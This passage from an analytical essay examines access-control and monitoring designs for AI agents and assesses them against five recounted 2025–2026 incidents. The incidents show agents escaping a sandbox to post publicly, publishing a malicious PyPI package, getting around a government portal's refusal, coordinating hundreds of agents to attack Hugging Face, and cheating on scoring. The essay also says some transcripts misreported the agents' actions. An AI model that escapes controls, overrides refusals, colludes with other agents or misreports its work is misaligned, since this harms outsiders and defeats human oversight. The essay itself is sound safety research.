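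Osogami offers the length limit as a baseline for further research and acknowledges that length is not a direct measure of risk. In a company, the limit would also interrupt harmless work. With a limit of 50, a job of 1,000 harmless actions would stop about 20 times, and each time somebody would have to make sense of 50 actions. A length limit may still be useful as an extra safeguard against harms that nobody has thought of.

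### Permissions that depend on history

Computer security researchers were working on combinations decades before AI agents existed. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), formalised a rule that British financial firms already had to follow. A market analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash put each company's files in a dataset and group competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. An analyst may open a file only if

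- it belongs to a company whose files the analyst has already opened, or
- the analyst has opened nothing from any company in that conflict class.

Suppose a firm advises Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst may open any client's files. Once she opens a file from Oil Company A, she can still open Bank A's files but not Oil Company B's. If she had started with Oil Company B, Oil Company A's files would be closed to her instead. A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because each company's files become forbidden only after she has read its competitor's. The computer therefore needs a table N, with a row for each person and a column for each file, that records who has opened what.

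Two people can get around a Chinese Wall together even though neither opens a forbidden file. One analyst reads Oil Company A's plans and copies them into Bank A's folder, where a colleague who works for Bank A and Oil Company B reads them. Brewer and Nash prevent this with a second rule, which lets a person write to a company's files only if they can't read confidential files from any other company. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) points out that this rule lets a person write to only one object, and only early in the system's life, and proposes a more flexible version.

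For AI agents, the wall has to apply wherever the information can go. Brewer and Nash warn against treating each combination of a user and a running program as a new person, because one user could then open competing datasets through different programs. A company would make the same mistake if it gave each session of an agent a blank access history while all sessions shared a memory file. The wall also works by withholding context, so a firm that covers five competing car makers needs at least five analysts, or five agents with separate memories. This is full fragmentation on a small scale, and it suits cases where combining the information is itself the harm.

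The false supplier case calls for a rule that restricts actions instead of reading. The obvious rule gives each job to a fixed group, so that clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), found this more rigid than the way real offices work. A purchasing officer with spare time will help enter a backlog of invoices, which is safe as long as she doesn't verify the ones she entered. They proposed that a user may perform a step on an item only if the user is authorised for that kind of step and has performed no other step on that item.

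To enforce the rule, the system gives each invoice a label with a space for every kind of step, and fills in the name of whoever performs it. Before the next step, it checks that the new person's name isn't already there. Nash and Poland also allowed for lunch breaks, when the only person who can authorise a payment may be the one who verified the invoice. If the system refuses, staff will borrow each other's passwords. Instead, a colleague authorised to verify can repeat that step and take responsibility for it, so that the first person can authorise the payment.

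*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) relaxed the rule further. Under its history-based separation of duty, one person may take several steps on the same item, but never all the steps of a task. The system records who acted, what they did and what they did it to. A policy can also fix the order of some steps and leave others free. For example, a purchase order must exist before anyone approves it, but two approvers may sign in either order.

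This rule fits confined splitting well because it restricts only the step that would complete the dangerous combination, and the agent keeps its full context. The company's agent could create a supplier and approve its invoice, but another party would have to make the payment. If an employee had created the supplier, the agent could approve the invoice and pay it alone.

The supplier, the invoice and the payment are separate records, so a label on the invoice alone wouldn't show who created the supplier. Simon and Zurko avoid this problem by applying the rule to a "collection of targets" as well as to a single one, but someone has to define the collection. The other party also has to differ in more than name, because a second copy of the same agent would pass the software's check but make the same mistake.

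### What a monitor can enforce

These rules rely on a monitor that watches an agent's steps and stops it before a forbidden one. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out what any such monitor can enforce if it sees one run of a program as it happens and knows nothing about the future or about other possible runs. Write p(σ) if the run σ obeys a rule, τσ for a partial run τ that continues with σ, and σ[..i] for the first i steps of σ. An enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

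- **It judges each run alone.** A system obeys the rule if p(σ) holds for every run σ it can produce, without any comparison between runs.
- **Nothing later can repair a violation.** If p(τ) is false, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
- **A violation happens at a definite step.** If p(σ) is false, there is some i for which p(σ[..i]) is already false.

Rules of this kind are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some specified bad thing never happens. "No agent pays a supplier that it created" is a safety property because the violation occurs at the payment, and the monitor needs only a record of who created the supplier. Basin et al. (2012) also classify history-based access rules as enforceable. The history-based rules above are therefore possible to enforce.

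A monitor can block incorrect payments but can't make the agent pay, so it can't enforce the rule "the agent eventually pays every valid invoice." This rule is not a safety property, because the agent could still pay an invoice however long it has been waiting, so no step definitely breaks the rule.

Rules about revealing information fail for another reason, which applies to the leaked prices. Suppose the agent reads one customer's contract and then tells another customer, "Our prices start at $40." Whether this discloses anything from the contract depends on what the agent would have written if the contract had named a different price. The monitor can't see that because that run never happened.

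A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak. In Schneider's example, no program may send a message after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule has two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and from then on rejects every attempt to send. Waghmare and Sufi's restriction on outgoing calls has much the same form. The drawback is that the agent also can't send a harmless message, such as a thank-you note, unless someone approves it.

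A monitor that checks only steps may also be unable to distinguish between intentions. If one agent creates a supplier in good faith and another does it to steal, their recorded steps may be identical, so the monitor has to treat them alike. The rule about suppliers works because it forbids those steps whatever the agent's intention.

Schneider's result also sets only an outer limit, because a monitor can't enforce every safety property. For example, it can't enforce a rule that nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource, since it can't stop time from passing. The monitor also has to see every relevant step, and the agent must be unable to alter the monitor's records. The word "send" in the rule has to cover every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. If the agent can write and run its own programs, it is hard to list them all.

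### Rules for whole trajectories

Research in 2026 applies the same idea to language-model agents. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the violations companies care about often belong to a sequence and not to any one action. Reading a database is innocuous, but reading it and then emailing an outsider may be a leak. They describe a rule as a function

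probability of violation = f(agent, steps so far, proposed step, state of the organisation)

which a system outside the agent evaluates before each step. An ordinary list of permissions is the special case that ignores the steps so far. A written instruction makes bad sequences less likely but doesn't evaluate them. Human approval is one more step that a rule can demand, and the rule has to determine when to ask and what to show the approver. The forbidden combinations in Muruaga's six-part check are a simple version of such a function, with only two answers.

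Kaptein and colleagues' hardest example involves two agents at a financial firm, one that advises clients and one that trades. The advising agent reads about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task. The trading agent's answer combines information that the firm must keep separate, even though each agent acted within its permissions. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that the rules have to cover all the agents in an organisation together. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The function also assumes that someone can estimate the probability of a violation, and they list risk calibration as an open problem.

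*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) provides some experimental evidence. In the main test, a planning agent works for an organisation called Alpha. It has a confidential file and a task that needs a specialist. Alpha has its own specialist, but the agent often earns more points by using one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only after approval or an authorised removal of its sensitive content. If the system blocks an action, the agent can try another, up to six actions in all.

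Some scenarios could mislead a guard without a memory. An ordinary change to a file, such as a new label, could switch the file's visible permission to "allowed" although nobody with authority had lifted the restriction. Relabelling a file was acceptable, and so was sending a file marked as allowed, but doing both broke the original rule. One guard checked only the visible permission, while another checked the original restriction and any authorised changes to it.

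Four models each worked through 96 scenarios under six arrangements, for 2,304 runs. These runs formed the core of a set of studies with 5,280 runs in total. The table shows four of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Runs that broke the rule (of 384) | Runs that finished properly (of 384) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Detailed written rule, no guard | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Guard that checks the visible permission | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
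| Guard that checks the original restriction | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

The guard without a memory failed 22 times, all in the 96 runs with the trap. The guard that checked the original restriction had no failures in those runs. Across all its scenarios, it blocked a forbidden attempt in 51 runs, and the agent still finished the task safely in 44 of them. So blocking the last step of a harmful combination usually didn't waste the earlier work.

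The written rule did equally well, and under it the agents never attempted a forbidden action. In the separation-of-duties test described earlier, by contrast, models with a written instruction permitted most dangerous operations. One likely reason for the difference is that this rule stated explicitly that relabelling doesn't remove a restriction, which covered a combination its author already knew about.

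The numbers are not failure rates for real systems. Abdullah X built the weakness into the first guard on purpose and told the agents what that guard checked. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, produced 18 of the 22 failures, and two of the other three produced none. The tasks were small and artificial, and only one agent in each run made decisions. Even a result of 0 in 384 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 1%. The experiment does show that the second guard needed very little memory. It had to track where the file's restriction came from and who had lawfully changed it, but not the agent's reasoning.

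### A checker that sees everything

That guard worked because someone had identified the dangerous combination in advance. To recognise a new one, a checker needs information about what the agent has read, what it has done and what its goal is. With the two financial agents, it needs this for both. Dividing the work was meant to keep any single party from having all this information together. Hyland and colleagues' warning about a coordinator with access to everything also applies here, because a checker that could see every agent's work and also release money would be the most powerful party in the company.

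It would also have a lot to read. If it reread the whole history before each of 1,000 actions, it would read 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 records. If it reread the history only for the 27 requests in the earlier example, spread evenly through the job, it would read about 13,500. A running summary requires much less reading than either, but somebody has to decide in advance which facts the summary keeps.

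The usual reply to the worry about the checker's power is that it should only be able to refuse, so it can't pay, send or deploy anything. Schneider's analysis supports this up to a point, because ruling out more of a system's possible runs can never break a safety property. A mistaken refusal therefore can't itself make a forbidden payment. Adding a party with a veto also doesn't reduce the number of others who must agree, although they may read less carefully if they rely on that party.

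But refusals can also do harm. They can delay wages, a security fix or the restoration of a broken site. Safety properties don't cover these delays because they exclude rules that something must happen. A veto can also steer decisions. If the agent proposes eight suppliers in turn and the checker refuses seven, the checker has in effect chosen the supplier, though only from the agent's list. Choosing one of eight conveys three bits, by the same arithmetic that limits how much a human's choice shapes a plan in Drexler's scheme. That is little for one purchase, but it adds up over a year.

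A refusal also reveals information. If the checker stops the trading agent from buying one company's shares and gives no reason, the agent can guess that a deal is pending. An explanation would reveal even more. A checker that can only refuse still holds everybody's secrets, so anyone who breaks into it gets them all.

The reply is therefore right about direct action, but the checker can still do harm. A company can reduce the remaining risk by letting staff overrule refusals and by exempting a few protective actions, such as restoring a backup. It can also avoid building a single checker with access to everything. Schneider points out that several monitors can each enforce a simple rule, and an action goes ahead only if they all allow it. One monitor could be given only the records of who created, approved and paid each supplier. Another could be given the record of which client's files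 each agent had opened, but not their contents, since the table in the Chinese Wall policy records only access.

If a monitor can refuse any step, every step is technically a gated action with one automated approver. This can still be fast, since Muruaga's whole check took a fraction of a millisecond. Confined splitting would then require several parties to approve only the short list of irreversible and high-stakes actions, and apply narrow automatic rules to everything else.

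Narrow monitors catch only combinations that somebody has written down. To catch others, the company can show the approvers of a gated action a fuller history of the steps that led to it. But approvers see that history only when they already have a request to review, so it doesn't help when the harm can happen without a gated action. The slanted reports require no such action, and it is hard to see what rule about them a monitor could enforce. The manager's best protection against them is probably to have sources of information other than the agent.

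## What recorded incidents show about the design

So far the evidence for and against confined splitting has come mostly from invented examples, small experiments and other fields. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 allow a rougher check of all four premises in real systems. None of the published accounts mentions a step that needed approval from two parties, so any claim about what a gate or an approver would have done is a judgement, made easier by hindsight.

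### A deletion and a publication

The Replit agent's deletion of a user's database in July 2025 is the simplest case, because a single recognisable step did the damage. Almost any list of actions that need approval would have included it. An approver would have needed to know whether the database was live and whether a working copy existed. The agent was wrong about the copy, so approvers would have had to check for themselves. Two approvers who did so would probably have refused, or at least waited for a trial restore. But a saved checkpoint limited the loss, so the case supports snapshots at least as much as approvers.

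The second case also involved a single harmful step, but a safeguard was already in place to prevent it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. When the model found a significant improvement, it had conflicting instructions about where to post it. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to prevent any outside posting, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this one kept trying for about an hour until it got out and posted the result.

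OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, one of them by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Any definition that treats disclosure as irreversible would have covered this step. A test for high impact might have missed it, because the harm was small and the other contestants benefited.

An approver who saw only the request could easily have agreed to it, since the result was genuine and the contest called for it. To know to refuse, the approver would have needed to see OpenAI's original instruction about Slack. Even a well-informed approver might not have prevented the post, because the sandbox was already supposed to block all outside posts and failed to. If the approval system had relied on the same sandbox, the model could probably have posted without asking.

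### A real registry mistaken for a simulated one

Anthropic disclosed the third case on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Claude Mythos 5 was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the exercise. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of that company's systems.

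Publishing a package that other machines install automatically meets the usual definitions of irreversible and high-stakes, but only if the registry is real. Publishing in a sealed simulation harms nobody, so a company would have little reason to require approval for it. Anthropic and its partner both believed the environment was sealed. Two approvers with the same briefing would probably have approved the package, for the same reason that Bybit's signers approved the theft. An approver who tested the machine's network connection would have been more useful than several who read the model's plan. Before each exercise, a separate service could also confirm that the environment is sealed.

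Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. It never revisited that conclusion. In two other incidents from the same review, an older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but they illustrate why a gate shouldn't depend on the agent's own view of whether an action has real effects.

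The trigger for resource-acquiring actions offered an earlier chance to intervene. Before it could publish anything, the model registered email and PyPI accounts and tried to obtain money for a phone number. In an exercise about a fictional company, this request might have led an attentive approver to ask whether the exercise was really sealed off from the outside world. This is optimistic, since the approver could also have assumed that the phone service and the money were part of the simulation.

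### Reading after a refusal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when an Australian government portal refused it access to some information. The portal provides statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got around the refusal and opened non-public files. It obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

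Many schemes would have let the agent open those files without approval, because reading changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi's rule for outgoing calls is meant for a different danger, that an agent will pass on what it has read. The trigger for resource acquisition fits better if it counts access that somebody else has refused as a new permission. A company that thinks only of permissions on its own systems would miss such access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that, according to the authorities, the agent also wrote files to an internal server. Most schemes would require approval for a change to someone else's server, if the software recognised it as a change.

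"Open a file on a government statistics site" looks like ordinary research, so an approver would have needed to know that the portal had already denied access. An approver who saw that refusal seems unlikely to have agreed unless OpenAI could show that it had permission. A fixed rule might work without an approver if it stopped the agent, once a site had denied access, from seeking the same material by another route until its principal confirmed that the agent was entitled to it. The software would have to distinguish refusals from faults, since it is reasonable to try again when a page fails to load.

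Such a rule would also save staff time. Suppose an agent on a research job tries to open 200 pages and is refused access to ten. If two human approvers each spent five minutes on every refusal, the review would take 100 minutes of staff time. Treating the refusals as final would take none, though the agent would have to finish without those pages.

Later review would have been a poor substitute for a gate here. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the investigation will also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach. Emails and texts reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were delays in Canberra too.

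### An attack divided among 700 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises, intending to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

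The agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises so they could cheat. They expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI wasn't running one.

The agents divided the work, with some coordinating and others specialising in one part of the attack. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments directly or indirectly from a single coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% soon joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

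The agents had separate tasks, but none needed another's consent to act. In the terms of *AuthorityLens*, OpenAI had replicated authority without separating it. The episode also suggests that AI approvers built from the agents' own model might help the agents if the approvers and agents could exchange messages freely, though it didn't test this.

Several later steps fit the usual definitions. The agents obtained other people's credentials, which made them more capable, and they changed another company's systems. Many earlier steps, such as fetching a software package or leaving a note for another agent, would probably not have been on any list of such actions. Every route to Hugging Face required a connection to the outside, so the harm had a bottleneck. OpenAI had put a barrier there, but it failed.

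The number of agents would also have made an approver's task much harder, just as repeated requests from one agent do. If 700 agents each try the same critical step once, a reviewer who judges each attempt separately and wrongly approves 1% has about a 99.9% chance of letting at least one through. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is still about 50%. Since these agents shared what they found, a single success could have helped them all. A gate for many agents would therefore need to record refusals across the whole group and pause every agent when several request the same forbidden step.

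People at OpenAI had opportunities to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the exercise. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found evidence that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, replaced it and closed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

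Whoever approved the restart needed to know whether engineers had repaired the service, and also that agents had been leaving each other messages since May, which was a reason to expect them to look for new routes. Responders had noticed the message board in June, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several warnings. These decisions are the closest the five incidents come to a test of premise 2, although they were not split approvals. The people involved had too little of the relevant information in one place, and they let the work continue.

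OpenAI has since changed the default and now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also replayed some of the agents' runs with a second model reviewing tool calls that needed extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is encouraging for premise 1, but the runs came from a known attack, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often the reviewer would stop harmless work.

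A reviewer also needs a record the agent can't change. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined misreported some actions, though only in small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors use. The outside investigators may have missed some activity because they spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

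### Comparing the failures

The table distinguishes three kinds of failure. In classification failures, nobody treated a dangerous step as dangerous. In enforcement failures, no barrier outside the agent stopped the action. In composition failures, the harm built up through steps that each looked minor. The second and third columns are judgements.

| Incident | Step to gate | Would the usual definitions catch it? | Main failure |
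|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Deleting the data | Yes | Enforcement |
| GitHub posting | Posting outside the company | Yes, as disclosure | Enforcement |
| Malicious package | Opening accounts, then publishing | Only if somebody knows the registry is real | Classification |
| Medicare files | Seeking access after a refusal | Often not | Classification |
| Hugging Face attack | Connecting outside, using others' credentials | The later steps, but few of the earlier ones | Composition and enforcement |

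Weak enforcement also contributed to the package and Medicare cases, since the package exercise had an open internet connection and the Medicare portal's own barriers failed. Adding more actions to a company's list would gain it little if the agent could still perform them without going through the gate. In the package, Medicare and Hugging Face cases, much of the harm fell on outsiders. A list that protects only the principal's own data and money would miss such harm, so it should also include actions that affect other people's systems.

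The GitHub, Medicare and Hugging Face cases also involved agents that kept going after something had blocked them. This behaviour makes U, the harm from ungated steps, depend partly on what the gate refuses. In OpenAI's exercises, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A firm refusal can likewise make a task impossible to complete, so it seems wise to give a refused agent an acceptable way to finish, such as reporting what it couldn't do, instead of leaving it to pursue the original goal. None of the five incidents tests whether this would be enough.

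After the GitHub case and similar ones, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a model's work and can pause it for the user to inspect. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on a shared machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. A gate has to classify a command before anyone knows the outcome, and by that standard this one was arguably high-impact.

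The monitor also bears on premise 3. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these occurred, and the other accounts give no better measure of the burden approval would have imposed.

### What the record leaves out

Incidents that an approval gate prevented rarely become news. Suppose approvers at many companies receive 1,000 dangerous requests in a year and refuse 950. The other 50 may become public incidents, and anyone who studied only those would conclude that approvers always fail. The five cases can therefore show ways safeguards fail, but not how often.

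Incident records also leave out harm that nobody notices. Anthropic found its three incidents only after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search 141,006 past runs. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not detected anything. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. That rate covers only cybersecurity exercises in which Claude could have reached the internet, so it can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen with agents that answer emails or maintain software.

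Four of the five incidents also happened in AI companies' own tests. In the package and Hugging Face cases, the models ran with reduced safeguards, as both Anthropic and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explain. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. If so, these tests overstate the danger from a customer's agent. But AI companies keep detailed records of their tests and have staff who can search them, whereas an ordinary business might never discover a similar incident.

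Companies could fill part of this gap by publishing how many requests their approvers refuse. Someone would also have to check a sample of the refused requests and judge how many would have done harm, because approvers who blocked mostly harmless work could have just as many refusals.
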